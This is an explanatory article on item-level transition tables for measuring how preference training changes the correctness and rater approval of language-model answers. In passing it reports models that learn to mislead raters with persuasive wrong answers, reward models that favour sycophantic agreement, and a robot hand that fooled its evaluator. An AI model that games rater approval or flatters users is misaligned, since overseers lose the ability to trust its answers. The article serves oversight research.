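# Item-level transition tables for answers before and after preference training

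## Background: why a rise in rater approval needs explaining

An item-level transition table compares a language model's answers before and after its developers train it on human preferences. An item is one question that both versions of the model answer. For each item, the table records whether each version's answer was correct and whether a human rater approved it. Raters often approve more answers after this training, but approval can rise for several reasons, and in some cases the answers are no more accurate than before.

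### How preference training works

Preference training adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One early demonstration, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips of the robot and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. Software fitted a scoring rule to those choices, and the robot learned by trial and error to earn a high score. This took about 900 choices. A scoring rule that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier flip.

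Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in three stages. Contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. The last stage used no human labels. The language model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, and an optimisation algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

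*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process, which now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Some forms of preference training skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The earlier and later models in a transition table should therefore differ only in preference training. If the developers also trained the later model on checkable mathematics problems, an improvement in its mathematics would be weak evidence of what preference training did.

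A small amount of mathematics shows what the optimisation does to the answers. Developers usually reward high scores while penalising the model for drifting far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the ideal solution to that problem, which has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the optimisation. Training of this kind reweights answers that the earlier model could already have given. A yes-or-no feature of an answer, such as agreeing with the user, becomes more common on a given question exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher among answers that have it than among those that lack it. The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of the earlier model's answers with the feature, so the share will barely change on a question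 where almost all or almost none of those answers had it.

The formula has no term for correctness. Correctness can be one of the features that training amplifies, but only if correct answers tend to get higher rewards.

### Where approval and correctness part

Models often get higher rewards after preference training. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the outputs of their largest trained model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The trained models also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On tasks that required answers based only on a supplied text, they made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But training also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the researchers changed the procedure to reduce these losses.

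The comparisons have a weakness because they record only what a rater preferred. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need only be better than the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may be wrong. A related problem had already appeared in the 2017 robot experiments, when a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluator could not judge depth from the video, so OpenAI had to add visual cues to the scene.

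Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, and instructed a model to write 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Because the responses were written to instruction, this figure describes the reward models and not how often a chatbot agrees unprompted. The researchers then had an ordinary model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Picking from a larger batch increased agreement with the user's mistake on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others. One reward model can therefore push some answers towards the truth and others away from it in the same training run, and an average over all the questions will not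 show the two effects separately.

Raters who lack the time or knowledge to check an answer have to judge it by something other than its truth. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but think raters are probably reliable when one response is clearly better than another. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more fluent and plausible. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system. Participants relied more on the system's answers, both right and wrong, when it added an explanation. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations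 for wrong answers did so.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves. Each person saw eight answers, four of them correct. One group saw only the answers and approved 57.3% of them. Another group also saw an explanation arguing that each answer was right, and approved 66.0%. Because half the answers were correct in both groups, the entire 8.7-point difference came from how participants judged them.

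Approval rose with no rise in accuracy, but most of the increase came from people accepting correct answers. Approval of correct answers was 60.4% without the explanation and 74.0% with it, while approval of wrong answers was 54.2% and 58.0%. Since half the answers were correct, correct answers accounted for about 6.8 of the 8.7 points and wrong ones for only 1.9. The paper calls the explanations persuasive but not informative, but this breakdown does not clearly show that they fooled people. Each group judged roughly a hundred wrong answers, too few to tell a four-point gap from chance, and even the larger gap on correct answers is only about two standard errors.

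### The data a transition table needs

Both models have to answer the same questions. If each model gets its own sample of questions, the averages may still be comparable, but nobody can tell how the answer to any particular question changed.

Every answer then needs a gold label, a reference judgement of whether it is correct, made independently of the rater. The label can come from a panel of readers with no time limit for a question about a long text, or from a suite of unit tests (automatic checks of a program's output) for code. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used both sources. Gold labels can also be wrong. The most worrying errors are those that the labellers share with the raters, because a wrong answer that both accept will enter the table as correct and rightly approved.

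The remaining requirement is a rater's decision to approve each answer as correct or reject it. The win rates that developers often publish don't provide this, because they only measure which of two answers people liked better. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, report that labelers preferred one model's outputs 85% of the time, but the labelers may have thought both answers were right or both were wrong.

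Raters should also be blind to which model wrote each answer. Someone who expects the newer model to be better may approve its answers more readily, which would appear in the table as an effect of training. Besides removing the model's name, the organisers should mix the two models' answers together and give all the raters the same instructions and time limit. It also helps if no rater sees the same question twice, since a person who has already worked through a problem will judge the second answer with more knowledge than the first. The drawback is that different people will then usually judge the two answers to an item.

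Correctness and verdicts are both binary here. If raters report their confidence on a scale, someone has to choose a cut-off before counting.

### Four states and three rates

With a gold label and a verdict, every answer falls into one of four states:

- CA: correct and approved
- CR: correct and rejected
- WA: wrong and approved
- WR: wrong and rejected

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions, with these results:

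| | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | CA: 40 | CR: 10 | 50 |
| Answer wrong | WA: 20 | WR: 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The approval rate is the share of all answers that raters approve, (CA + WA) / 100, or 60%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, (CA + CR) / 100, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approve, WA / (WA + WR), which is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

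People sometimes confuse the false positive rate with the share of approved answers that are wrong, WA / (CA + WA), which in this example is 20 out of 60, or 33%. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. With the supporting explanation, the false positive rate was higher (58.0% against 54.2%), but a smaller share of the approved answers was wrong (43.9% against 47.3%), because the approval rate for correct answers was higher by a much larger margin.

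### What separate averages leave open

Suppose this model then goes through preference training and answers the same 100 questions again, and its approval rate rises from 60% to 70%. There are three possible explanations. Wrong answers that raters used to reject may have become correct. Wrong answers may have stayed wrong but won approval, perhaps because the later model's arguments for them are more persuasive. Or raters may have started to recognise correct answers that they used to reject, perhaps because the later model's explanations are clearer.

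The table below works out each of these in its pure form, and adds a mixed case at the end.

| What happened to the items | Accuracy | Approval rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, for comparison | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Ten went from WR to CA (wrong answers fixed) | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Ten went from WR to WA (wrong answers newly approved) | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Ten went from CR to CA (correct answers newly recognised) | 50% | 70% | 40% |
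| Ten went from WR to CA and ten others from CA to WA | 50% | 70% | 60% |

The approval rate is the same in all four outcomes. Accuracy distinguishes the first, where training only fixed ten answers, but it cannot separate the other three. The false positive rate helps identify the case of newly recognised answers, but it also rises when training only fixes answers. No wrong answer gained approval in that case. The ten fixed answers left the group of wrong answers, so raters now approve 20 out of 40 wrong answers instead of 20 out of 50.

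In the mixed case, training corrected ten wrong answers and made ten correct answers wrong, and raters approved the latter ten both before and after the change. The later model ends up with 40 answers in CA, 10 in CR, 30 in WA and 20 in WR. The totals would be the same if ten wrong answers had gained approval and no answer had changed in correctness. Nobody can distinguish these cases from the two models' separate totals, but a user who had relied on the ten answers that became wrong would notice the difference. Distinguishing them requires matching each question's state before training with its state after, and counting the questions in each combination. A 4 by 4 table records these counts.

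## The sixteen cells and what each one means

Each row of the table is a state under the earlier model, and each column is a state under the later one. An item that moves from WR to CA, for example, belongs in the WR row and the CA column. Four starting states and four end states make sixteen cells. Every item falls into exactly one cell, so the counts add up to the number of items.

In words, the cells mean the following:

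| Earlier model | Later model: CA | Later model: CR | Later model: WA | Later model: WR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CA** | Correct and approved both times | Still correct, loses approval | Broken, still approved | Broken, loses approval |
| **CR** | Still correct, gains approval | Correct and rejected both times | Broken, gains approval | Broken, still rejected |
| **WA** | Fixed, still approved | Fixed, loses approval | Wrong and approved both times | Still wrong, loses approval |
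| **WR** | Fixed, gains approval | Fixed, still rejected | Still wrong, gains approval | Wrong and rejected both times |

Correctness divides this grid into four blocks of four cells. Both models answered correctly in the top left block and wrongly in the bottom right. The top right block holds the broken answers, which went from correct to wrong, and the bottom left holds the fixed answers, which went from wrong to correct. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) sorts test questions into the same four groups to study what models forget during further training. It counts question by question because recalling one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Its groups don't include a rater's verdict on each answer. Adding those two verdicts splits each group into four cells.

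The layout is much older than language models. Levenson's encyclopedia article *Panel Studies* describes how sociologists interview the same people twice and set out their first answers against their second in a "turnover table". Two yes-or-no attributes, each recorded twice, produce a "sixteenfold" table. In Levenson's invented example, 671 married couples say on two occasions whether they would vote to add fluoride to the local water. The husband's and wife's opinions combine into four states, as correctness and the rater's verdict do here.

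*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) uses a closely related 4 by 4 table to study the translation of mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean. Each translation gets two labels, one for whether it passes Lean's type checks and one for whether another model judges it faithful to the original statement. The table compares each problem's labels under a basic translation method with its labels under a method that tries again after an error.

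### What happens inside each block

In the top left block, both answers are correct, so only the verdict can differ. An item that moves from CR to CA is a real gain for users, who would otherwise have rejected a correct answer. An item that moves from CA to CR has lost its approval even though the answer is still correct, perhaps because the later model explains it badly.

The bottom right block has the same structure for wrong answers. The WR to WA cell counts questions where raters rejected the earlier model's wrong answer but approved the later model's wrong answer. A large count there is the most direct sign that the later model's errors have become harder to spot. The WA to WR cell counts questions where raters missed the earlier model's error but caught the later model's.

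Among the broken answers, CA to WR is the least dangerous cell because raters caught the new error. In CR to WR, raters wrongly rejected the earlier answer and rightly rejected the later one. In CR to WA, raters misjudged both answers, rejecting the correct one and approving the wrong one that replaced it. Items in CA to WA are the hardest to notice in practice, because raters approved both answers and a person who relies on their approval has no reason to suspect that the second is wrong.

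Developers hope corrected answers will fall in WR to CA, where both accuracy and approval improve. But they can also fall in WA to CA, where raters had already accepted the wrong answer, so approval doesn't change. In WR to CR, raters reject both the wrong answer and the correct one, while in WA to CR they accept the wrong answer and then reject the correct one.

An item can stay in the same state even if its answer changes. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about a simpler table, which shows whether a model answered school mathematics problems correctly with a cache on and with it off. The wording of the answers often differed substantially, but there was no consistent net loss of accuracy. Similarly, an item in CA to CA can have two very different explanations, and an item in WA to WA can have two different wrong answers. To learn why a verdict did or did not change,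 evaluators need to keep the text of both answers as well as the counts.

A cell also does not show why an item moved. Different people usually judge the two answers to an item, so a strict rater followed by a lenient one could put the item in WR to WA even if both answers were equally convincing.

### Where a change in approvals comes from

The earlier model's approvals are all the items in the CA and WA rows, which is eight cells. The later model's approvals are all the items in the CA and WA columns, which is also eight cells. Four cells belong to both groups: CA to CA, CA to WA, WA to CA and WA to WA. They contribute equally to the two totals and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is an exact identity:

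change in approvals = [(WR to CA) + (WR to WA) + (CR to CA) + (CR to WA)] − [(CA to CR) + (CA to WR) + (WA to CR) + (WA to WR)]

The first bracket counts the items that gained approval, and the second counts those that lost it. Neither total includes the remaining four cells, in which raters rejected both answers.

The change in the number of correct answers likewise equals the number of fixed answers minus the number of broken ones, whatever the verdicts. Questions answered correctly both times add the same amount to both accuracy scores, so any difference between the scores comes from questions answered correctly only once. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* to compare a model with a compressed version of itself.

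These identities give the net change, which is the moves in one direction minus the moves in the other. The gross change counts all the moves and can be much larger. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of the test items went from correct to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to correct. Accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, although about 7% of the items switched between correct and wrong. The model was given ordinary training on example answers, without human preferences, but the arithmetic is the same.

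A similar identity exists for any single state. In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, the number of translations that passed on both labels rose by 36 because 23, 14 and 2 problems arrived from the other three states and 3 left. Approval covers two states, so a move from one approved state to the other counts as neither an arrival nor a departure. CA to WA therefore does not appear in the approval identity, and training could turn any number of approved correct answers into approved wrong answers without changing the approval rate.

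Matching the verdicts item by item would not solve the problem either. An evaluator with both verdicts for every question but no gold labels would see "approved, approved" for items in both CA to WA and CA to CA. Correctness also changes without a change in verdict in WA to CA, CR to WR and WR to CR. Half of the eight cells for fixed and broken answers therefore show no change in approval data, even at the item level.

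### Two invented tables with identical totals

The two tables below are invented. Each follows 200 items, and the row and column totals, known as the margins, are included.

**Table A (invented)**

| Earlier model | Later: CA | Later: CR | Later: WA | Later: WR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 58 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 70 |
| CR | 10 | 17 | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| WA | 4 | 1 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| WR | 6 | 3 | 26 | 25 | 60 |
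| Total | 78 | 26 | 62 | 34 | 200 |

**Table B (invented)**

| Earlier model | Later: CA | Later: CR | Later: WA | Later: WR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 40 | 2 | 26 | 2 | 70 |
| CR | 4 | 18 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| WA | 6 | 1 | 28 | 5 | 40 |
| WR | 28 | 5 | 4 | 23 | 60 |
| Total | 78 | 26 | 62 | 34 | 200 |

The margins are the same in both. The earlier model answers 100 items correctly (70 + 30) and the later model 104 (78 + 26). Approvals rise from 110 to 140. The false positive rate rises from 40% (40 of 100 wrong answers) to 64.6% (62 of 96).

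Accuracy, the approval rate and the false positive rate determine a model's four state totals, so a study that reports all three for each model has in effect reported the margins. The earlier model has 100 wrong answers here, and a false positive rate of 40% puts 40 of them in WA and 60 in WR. The other 70 of its 110 approvals are in CA, and the remaining 30 correct answers are in CR. Wen and colleagues report correctness, approval and the raters' error rate separately for each model, all of which are margins, but they calculate the false positive rate only on items that both models got wrong, which requires matching the items.

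Saying that training made the model more persuasive and hardly any more accurate is fair for Table A but not for Table B. A reader who saw only the margins would probably conclude this about both, because in both tables approvals went up by 30 and correct answers by 4, while the false positive rate rose by almost 25 points.

| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Newly approved wrong answers (WR to WA) | 26 | 4 |
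| Fixed answers | 14 | 40 |
| Broken answers | 10 | 36 |
| Broken answers that raters approved both times (CA to WA) | 5 | 26 |
| Items that gained approval | 43 | 40 |
| Items that lost approval | 13 | 10 |

In Table A, 43 items gained approval and 13 lost it. Of the 43 gains, 26 were wrong answers that stayed wrong. In Table B, 40 items gained approval and 10 lost it. Of the 40 gains, 28 were wrong answers that became right. Both tables show a net gain of 30, so the approval totals could not distinguish the two cases, even if a rise of this size were clearly more than chance.

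In Table B, training made 36 of the 100 originally correct answers wrong, and raters approved 30 of those 36 wrong answers. Before training, they had approved the correct answers to 26 of these questions. The false positive rate rose mainly because training fixed many of the wrong answers that raters used to reject, while raters approved most of the newly wrong ones. On items that were wrong both before and after training, the false positive rate barely changes in Table B but rises steeply in Table A.

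If developers see Table A, they should find out what makes the later model's wrong answers more convincing, and perhaps give raters more time or better tools. If they see Table B, they should first find out why training makes so many correct answers wrong. Better raters would still help by catching these new errors, since raters currently approve most of them.

The number of wrong answers with approval (WA) rises from 40 to 62 in both tables. This rise of 22 is the number of items that entered WA minus the number that left it, not a count of "newly approved wrong answers". In Table A, 32 items entered and 10 left. In Table B, 34 entered and 12 left, and of the 34 that entered, only 4 had been wrong under the earlier model, while the other 30 had been correct.

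Swapping end states between pairs of items can turn Table A into something close to Table B without changing any row or column total. If an item in CA to CA swaps end states with an item in WR to WA, the two become CA to WA and WR to CA. Making this swap 21 times in Table A would leave 5 newly approved wrong answers, 35 fixed answers and 31 broken ones.

Levenson shows the same thing with employment figures. In 1963 and again in 1965, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed young men who had left school. Among those in the labour force both times, the share with jobs rose from 81% to 91%. About 298,000 of them had found work and 101,000 had lost it. Levenson then constructs two other tables with the same totals, one in which 197,000 men find work and nobody loses it, and another in which 397,000 find work and 200,000 lose it. The employment rates are identical in all three tables, but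 the risk of losing a job held in 1963 is very different.

Large movements in both directions, like the 40 fixed and 36 broken answers in Table B, do occur. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) examined models before and after training on newer text. The models that corrected many wrong answers also tended to lose more correct ones, and no training configuration produced large gains with almost no losses. Because that was a different kind of training, the results do not show how common tables like B are after preference training, but they are a good reason not to assume that stable accuracy means stable answers.

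How large these movements appear depends on the denominator. The 26 newly approved wrong answers in Table A are 13% of all 200 items, but 43% of the 60 wrong answers that raters had rejected under the earlier model. The 43% is a row percentage, a cell divided by its row total, and it estimates the chance that an item starting in WR will end in WA. The corresponding figure in Table B is 7%. Levenson uses row percentages to compare school-leavers with and without a high-school diploma. Employment rose by about nine points in both groups, but among those who had jobs in 1963, 1.6% of the graduates were out of work in 1965, compared with 11.2% of the dropouts.

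### What the totals still rule out

No cell can be larger than its row total or its column total. The earlier model has 60 items in WR and the later model has 62 in WA, so at most 60 items can have gone from WR to WA. Similarly, at most 30 can have gone from CR to CA, because only 30 started in CR.

There is also a lower limit. If a row and a column together contain more items than the whole table, some items must be in both. The two limits together are called Fréchet bounds, and *Bin-CE*, an article about a web tool for choosing outcomes in clinical trials, gives them in terms of probabilities. For a table of counts they become:

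larger of 0 and (row total + column total − number of items) ≤ cell ≤ smaller of row total and column total

For Tables A and B, every cell has a lower limit of zero, because even the largest row and column totals add up to only 70 + 78 = 148, which is less than 200. The number of newly approved wrong answers could therefore be anything from 0 to 60.

The lower limit becomes useful when a single state dominates. Suppose that on 200 hard questions, the earlier model has 150 items in WR and the later model has 90 in WA. Only 50 items started outside WR, so even if all of them ended in WA, the other 40 must have come from WR. The margins alone are enough to show that there are at least 40 newly approved wrong answers. An evaluator who cannot match the items can still learn something from separate averages, but mostly on questions that the earlier model nearly always got wrong and whose answers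 raters nearly always rejected.

The cells also limit one another. Once 26 of the 60 items in the WR row have gone to WA, only 34 are left for the other three cells in that row. *Random Item Response Data Generation Using a Limited-Information Approach*, a paper on simulating test results, describes a method that uses this limit to generate random tables with fixed margins. It fills in one cell at a time, choosing each value from the range that the totals still allow. In a 4 by 4 table with known margins, nine counts remain free, and separate averages don't provide them. Once those nine are set, the other seven follow by subtraction.

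Given this and the margins of Tables A and B, the entire increase of 30 approvals could come from a single transition, either WR to CA, WR to WA or CR to CA, with no other item gaining or losing approval.

The later model has 62 items in WA, up from 40, so the margins establish that on at least 22 of the 200 questions, users now get a wrong answer with a rater's approval where they did not before. In the first and third of these possibilities, none of these items were wrong answers that gained approval, so they must all have been correct answers that became wrong after training, moving from CA to WA. Finding out whether the earlier answers were in fact already wrong requires the matched items.

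## Answers that training fixed and answers it broke

Leaving out the raters' verdicts reduces the sixteen cells to four, because each block of the full table becomes a single count:

| Earlier model | Later: correct | Later: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Both correct | Broken |
| **Wrong** | Fixed | Both wrong |

Evaluators can fill in this smaller table using only gold labels, which is much cheaper than hiring raters, and several research groups have published such counts. The table can't measure persuasion because it doesn't separate wrong answers that raters approved from those they rejected. It does show whether accuracy stayed the same because few answers changed between right and wrong, or because training fixed about as many answers as it broke.

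### Net gain and turnover

Three figures summarise the table:

- net gain = (fixed − broken) / all items
- share kept = both correct / (both correct + broken)
- share fixed = fixed / (fixed + both wrong)

The net gain equals the change in accuracy. The share kept is the proportion of the earlier model's correct answers that are still correct after training, and the share fixed is the proportion of its errors that training corrected. Tables A and B have the same net gain but differ in everything else:

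| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 90 | 64 |
| Broken | 10 | 36 |
| Fixed | 14 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 86 | 60 |
| Net gain | 4 items (2%) | 4 items (2%) |
| Gross change (fixed + broken) | 24 items (12%) | 76 items (38%) |
| Share kept | 90% | 64% |
| Share fixed | 14% | 40% |

Tables A and B both show a gain of 4 items, but 24 items changed in Table A and 76 in Table B. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the items that changed.

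The two accuracy scores leave one number unknown. If training broke *b* answers here, it fixed *b* + 4. Since *b* could be anything from 0 to 96, the total number of answers fixed or broken could be as low as 4 or as high as 196. One more count, such as the number of broken answers, completes the table, so readers can sometimes reconstruct it from a paper that never prints it.

The earlier model's accuracy, *a*, connects the three figures:

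net gain = (1 − a) × share fixed − a × (1 − share kept)

Breaking a given share of correct answers lowers accuracy more when the earlier model was more accurate. If a model with 90% accuracy loses 5% of its correct answers, its accuracy drops by 4.5 points, and training would have to fix 45% of its errors to offset that loss.

### Flips behind stable accuracy

Researchers who study updates to machine-learning systems call a broken answer a "negative flip" and a fixed answer a "positive flip", as in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). The negative flip rate is the number of broken answers divided by the total number of items.

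*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) measured the negative flip rate for successive versions of open language models, each given the same extra training for a particular task. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by 0.17 points, from 72.74% to 72.91%. The negative flip rate was 10.27%, so fixed answers must have made up 10.44% of the items. In total, about a fifth of the answers changed between correct and wrong.

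The negative flip rate can mislead when the earlier model was weak. On grade-school mathematics problems, the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, two small models, had the lowest rate of the four updates in the study, at 2.01%. But Phi 1 had solved only 3.41% of the problems, so the update broke about 59% of its correct answers and the share kept was about 41%. The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 had a higher negative flip rate, 8.49%, but Llama 1 had solved 24.45% of the problems, so the share kept was also higher, at about 65%.

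Answers can also flip without any new training. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compressed models by storing their internal numbers with fewer bits. Across six compression methods, accuracy on seven tests stayed within about two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed between correct and wrong. The researchers call these changes "flips" and count the gross change, adding both directions together. They leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40%.

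The two directions nearly cancel, which is odd because any change to a correct answer on a four-option question breaks it, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer fixes it. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the "top margin", the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. Compression changes the probabilities slightly, so it can swap the top two options only if they were already close, and they tend to be closer when the model is wrong. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the gap averaged 0.758 for correct answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. One compression method changed 5.0% of that model's correct answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

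This explains only part of the balance. Suppose a model with those rates starts at 60% accuracy. Out of 100 questions, compression breaks 3 correct answers and changes about 5.3 wrong ones. If a third of those wrong answers changed to the correct option, fewer than 2 would be fixed. To offset the 3 broken answers, more than half must change to the correct option. That is plausible, because the correct option may often be the model's second choice when it narrowly gets a question wrong. Dutta and colleagues say the proportion is typically above a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

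*ELODI* (2022), a paper on reducing negative flips when a new model replaces an old one, reports that these flips typically include high-confidence mistakes as well as borderline cases.

Developers want a compressed model to behave like the original, so they see any flip as a sign of trouble, even one that corrects an error. But preference training is supposed to change answers. A high gross change shows that the trained model behaves differently, and the balance of fixed and broken answers shows whether it became more accurate.

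### Problems gained and lost in reinforcement learning

Some of the most detailed counts come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. These models were not trained on raters' preferences, so the results are evidence about turnover in answers, not about persuasion.

The researchers also define success differently. They sample hundreds or thousands of answers to each question and count it as solved if at least one is correct. A lost problem is therefore one that the earlier model solved at least once and the later model failed on every attempt.

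Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared models before and after this kind of training on mathematics, science, coding, language and factual questions. They sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each mathematics question in their main comparisons, and 1,024 or 2,048 to each question in the other subjects. The table below shows their results for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a larger mathematics model for about 20 passes over some 7,500 problems. They then tested it on 976 problems from other sources, sampling 256 answers to each.

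| | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither | Share kept | Share of earlier failures gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 93% | 6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 559 | 38 | 152 | 227 | 79% | 14% |

Both models lost about four problems for every one they gained, yet this kind of training usually makes a single attempt more likely to succeed. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's average single-attempt accuracy in mathematics rose from 54.5% to 65.4%.

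Which model scores higher can depend on the number of samples. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of the questions in one attempt and the earlier model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the earlier model solved 40% and ProRL only 30%. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every puzzle when they had 2,048 attempts. An evaluator would therefore record many fixed answers on those puzzles with one sample, but none with 2,048. A transition table normally has one answer from each model, so we shouldn't expect the four-to-one ratio of losses to gains to carry over to it.

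Here too, models with equal totals can solve different questions. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, the earlier and later models each solved 12 of 50 language questions, but only 10 were the same questions.

Many of the individual changes are uncertain, because a single lucky sample can move a problem from unsolved to solved. Chen and colleagues calculated that if a model's chance of solving a problem has not changed, five correct samples will all come from the later model only about 3% of the time. Of the 38 gained problems, 3 had five or more correct samples after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had five or more before it. The losses are therefore better established than the gains, although 68 of the 265 problems that the original model did not solve were solvable at two or more consecutive checkpoints during training.

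Chen and colleagues conclude that the training teaches models to solve new problems, but that continued practice on problems they can already solve stops them from finding other solutions. They ran a version that learned only from problems it had failed in all eight of its training attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved more than the original model on both tests. Earlier researchers had taken the overall decline as evidence that this kind of training adds no new abilities. The matched counts show why that inference is weak, since the total can fall even when the model makes real gains on some problems.

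Further training can avoid heavy losses. Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same dataset in two ways and tested both versions on 675 olympiad problems, with 256 samples per problem. Reinforcement learning gained 25 problems and lost 61, while supervised training, in which the model imitates example solutions, gained 49 and lost 25.

After training, a model may still solve a problem but no longer find some of its earlier solutions. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied number puzzles for which they could list every valid solution. They followed one model through reinforcement learning, with 150 puzzles and 320 samples per puzzle. Between two checkpoints, single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%. The later checkpoint still solved 64% of the puzzles the earlier one had solved, but it produced only 31% of the solutions the earlier one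 had found.

### What averages from preference training leave out

Studies of preference training often report only average scores. In *More RLHF, More Trust* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), four models with up to 7 billion parameters answered TruthfulQA's 817 questions in multiple-choice form before and after training on human preference data. Accuracy fell by 25% on average. Most of that fall came from the first stage of training, in which the models imitated the preferred responses, rather than from learning from comparisons.

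The average also barely limits how many answers training could have broken. If a model's accuracy falls from 40% to 30%, or from 327 correct answers to 245, training might have broken 82 answers and fixed none, or broken all 327 and fixed 245 others. In the first case, it would make sense to look for something the 82 questions have in common. The second would suggest a general change in how the model chooses among the options, such as a new tendency to favour one answer letter. The same uncertainty applies to the lower reading-comprehension scores that Ouyang and colleagues reported after RLHF.

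Harmon and colleagues provide item-level figures for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version on various multiple-choice tests. After correcting for guessing, they found that tuning broke 10.8% of answers and fixed 11.4%. The rates were less balanced within individual subjects. Tuning broke 7.3% of mathematics answers and fixed 19.3%, while in a small "culture" category (tasks about sports and film recommendations) it broke 25.3% and fixed 3.9%.

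The correction matters because a lucky guess followed by an unlucky one looks like forgetting. It assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks an option at random, and that the two models guess independently. With four options, every three wrong guesses then imply one lucky guess. If the questions in Table A had four options, the earlier model's 100 errors would imply about 33 lucky guesses, and the later model, which is wrong 48% of the time, would get about 16 of those questions wrong. The table has only 10 broken answers, so the correction would reduce the loss to zero. In Table B, it would leave 20 of the 36 broken answers. But the later model starts out as a copy of the earlier one, so the two may well make similar guesses, in which case the correction could remove real losses. It subtracts the same amount from the fixed answers, so the net gain usually stays the same.

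These figures do not isolate the effect of preference training, because instruction tuning can include other kinds of training. Also, only the base model's prompts included worked examples, and Harmon and colleagues found that the choice of prompt can change the measured losses considerably. Some apparent losses were only differences in format, such as when models trained heavily on code answered with a number but the test expected a letter.

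### Should a broken answer count for more?

In the net gain, one fixed answer cancels one broken answer. Whether this is fair depends partly on how people used the earlier model.

Users learn which tasks a model can handle, and may stop checking its work on them. If an update makes the model fail at one of those tasks, users have to relearn what it can do, as Echterhoff and colleagues point out, and they may act on some wrong answers first. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of addition. Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them for arithmetic. Later models could add 50-digit numbers and people began to treat them as calculators, which made a failure on 3913 + 92 much more damaging. The paper reports the proportions of right and wrong answers at each level of difficulty,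 which support the point about trust but don't show how many answers training broke.

People are more likely to have relied on answers that raters approved, so the full transition table can make this argument more precise. Before training, raters had approved 7 of the 10 broken answers in Table A and 28 of the 36 in Table B. The others had been correct but rejected, so fewer users would have depended on them.

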